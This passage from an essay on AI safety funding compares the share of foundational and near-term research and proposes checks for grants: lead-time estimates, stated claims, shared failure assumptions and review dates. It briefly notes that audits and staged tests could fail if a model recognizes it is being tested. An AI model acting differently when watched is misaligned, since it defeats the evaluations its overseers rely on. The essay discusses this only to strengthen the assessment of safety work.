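A lean toward near-term work would not necessarily be a mistake. Foundational work makes up somewhere between 11% and 21% of papers, which is close to the 20% that Levin's weights suggest for the invented agendas and well below the 43% under equal leverage. The comparison is very loose, because one set of figures counts papers and the other comes from made-up probabilities. But it suggests that people would still disagree about leverage even if they had perfect data on staffing. My best reading of the evidence is that foundational work has a small share of people and recently gained a much larger share of one funder's money.

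### Checks to make before a grant

Funders can improve their choices without settling any of this, by asking every applicant the same few questions and comparing the answers across the whole budget.

The applicant should estimate, as a range of dates, when a developer could use the result in a safety case. The applicant should also say how much of the work is sequential, because a bigger grant can't shorten that part. The funder can compare the applicant's past forecasts with what happened. If the applicant's last two projects took twice as long as planned, the funder should probably double the new lead time.

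Applicants should write down the claim their work would support, stated as narrowly as the evidence requires. If that claim depends on a model being unable to do something, they should write that down too. Applicants with good theoretical projects sometimes can't name a claim yet. A funder can still support a few people to find out whether the direction is sound, but should wait for a clearer answer before paying for a large programme.

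For each project, the funder should then record the assumption whose failure would do the most damage, and look for repeats. For example, audits and staged tests could both fail if a model recognizes that it is being tested. If most of the budget depends on one assumption, the next grant should go to work that doesn't need it, or to an experiment that tests it. The funder can measure some of this overlap by comparing which planted faults different auditing methods miss. If two methods each miss half of 100 faults and their failures are independent, about 25 faults should be missed by both. If 42 are missed by both, the second method adds much less than its own success rate suggests.

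Every grant also needs a review date and an agreed result that would change the funder's mind. A natural time to review a near-term method is when the next generation of models is released, because the funder can then see whether it still works. A theoretical project needs longer, perhaps a year or two, and a milestone that outsiders can check, such as ARC's goal of beating random testing. The review should come sooner if a new architecture appears, or if another safety argument based on models being unable to cause serious harm no longer holds. The most useful question at a review is how much work remains. If a group promised results in six years and, two years later, still needs six more, the funder should lower its estimate of the chance that the work arrives in time, and move the money unless the group can explain what it has learned.
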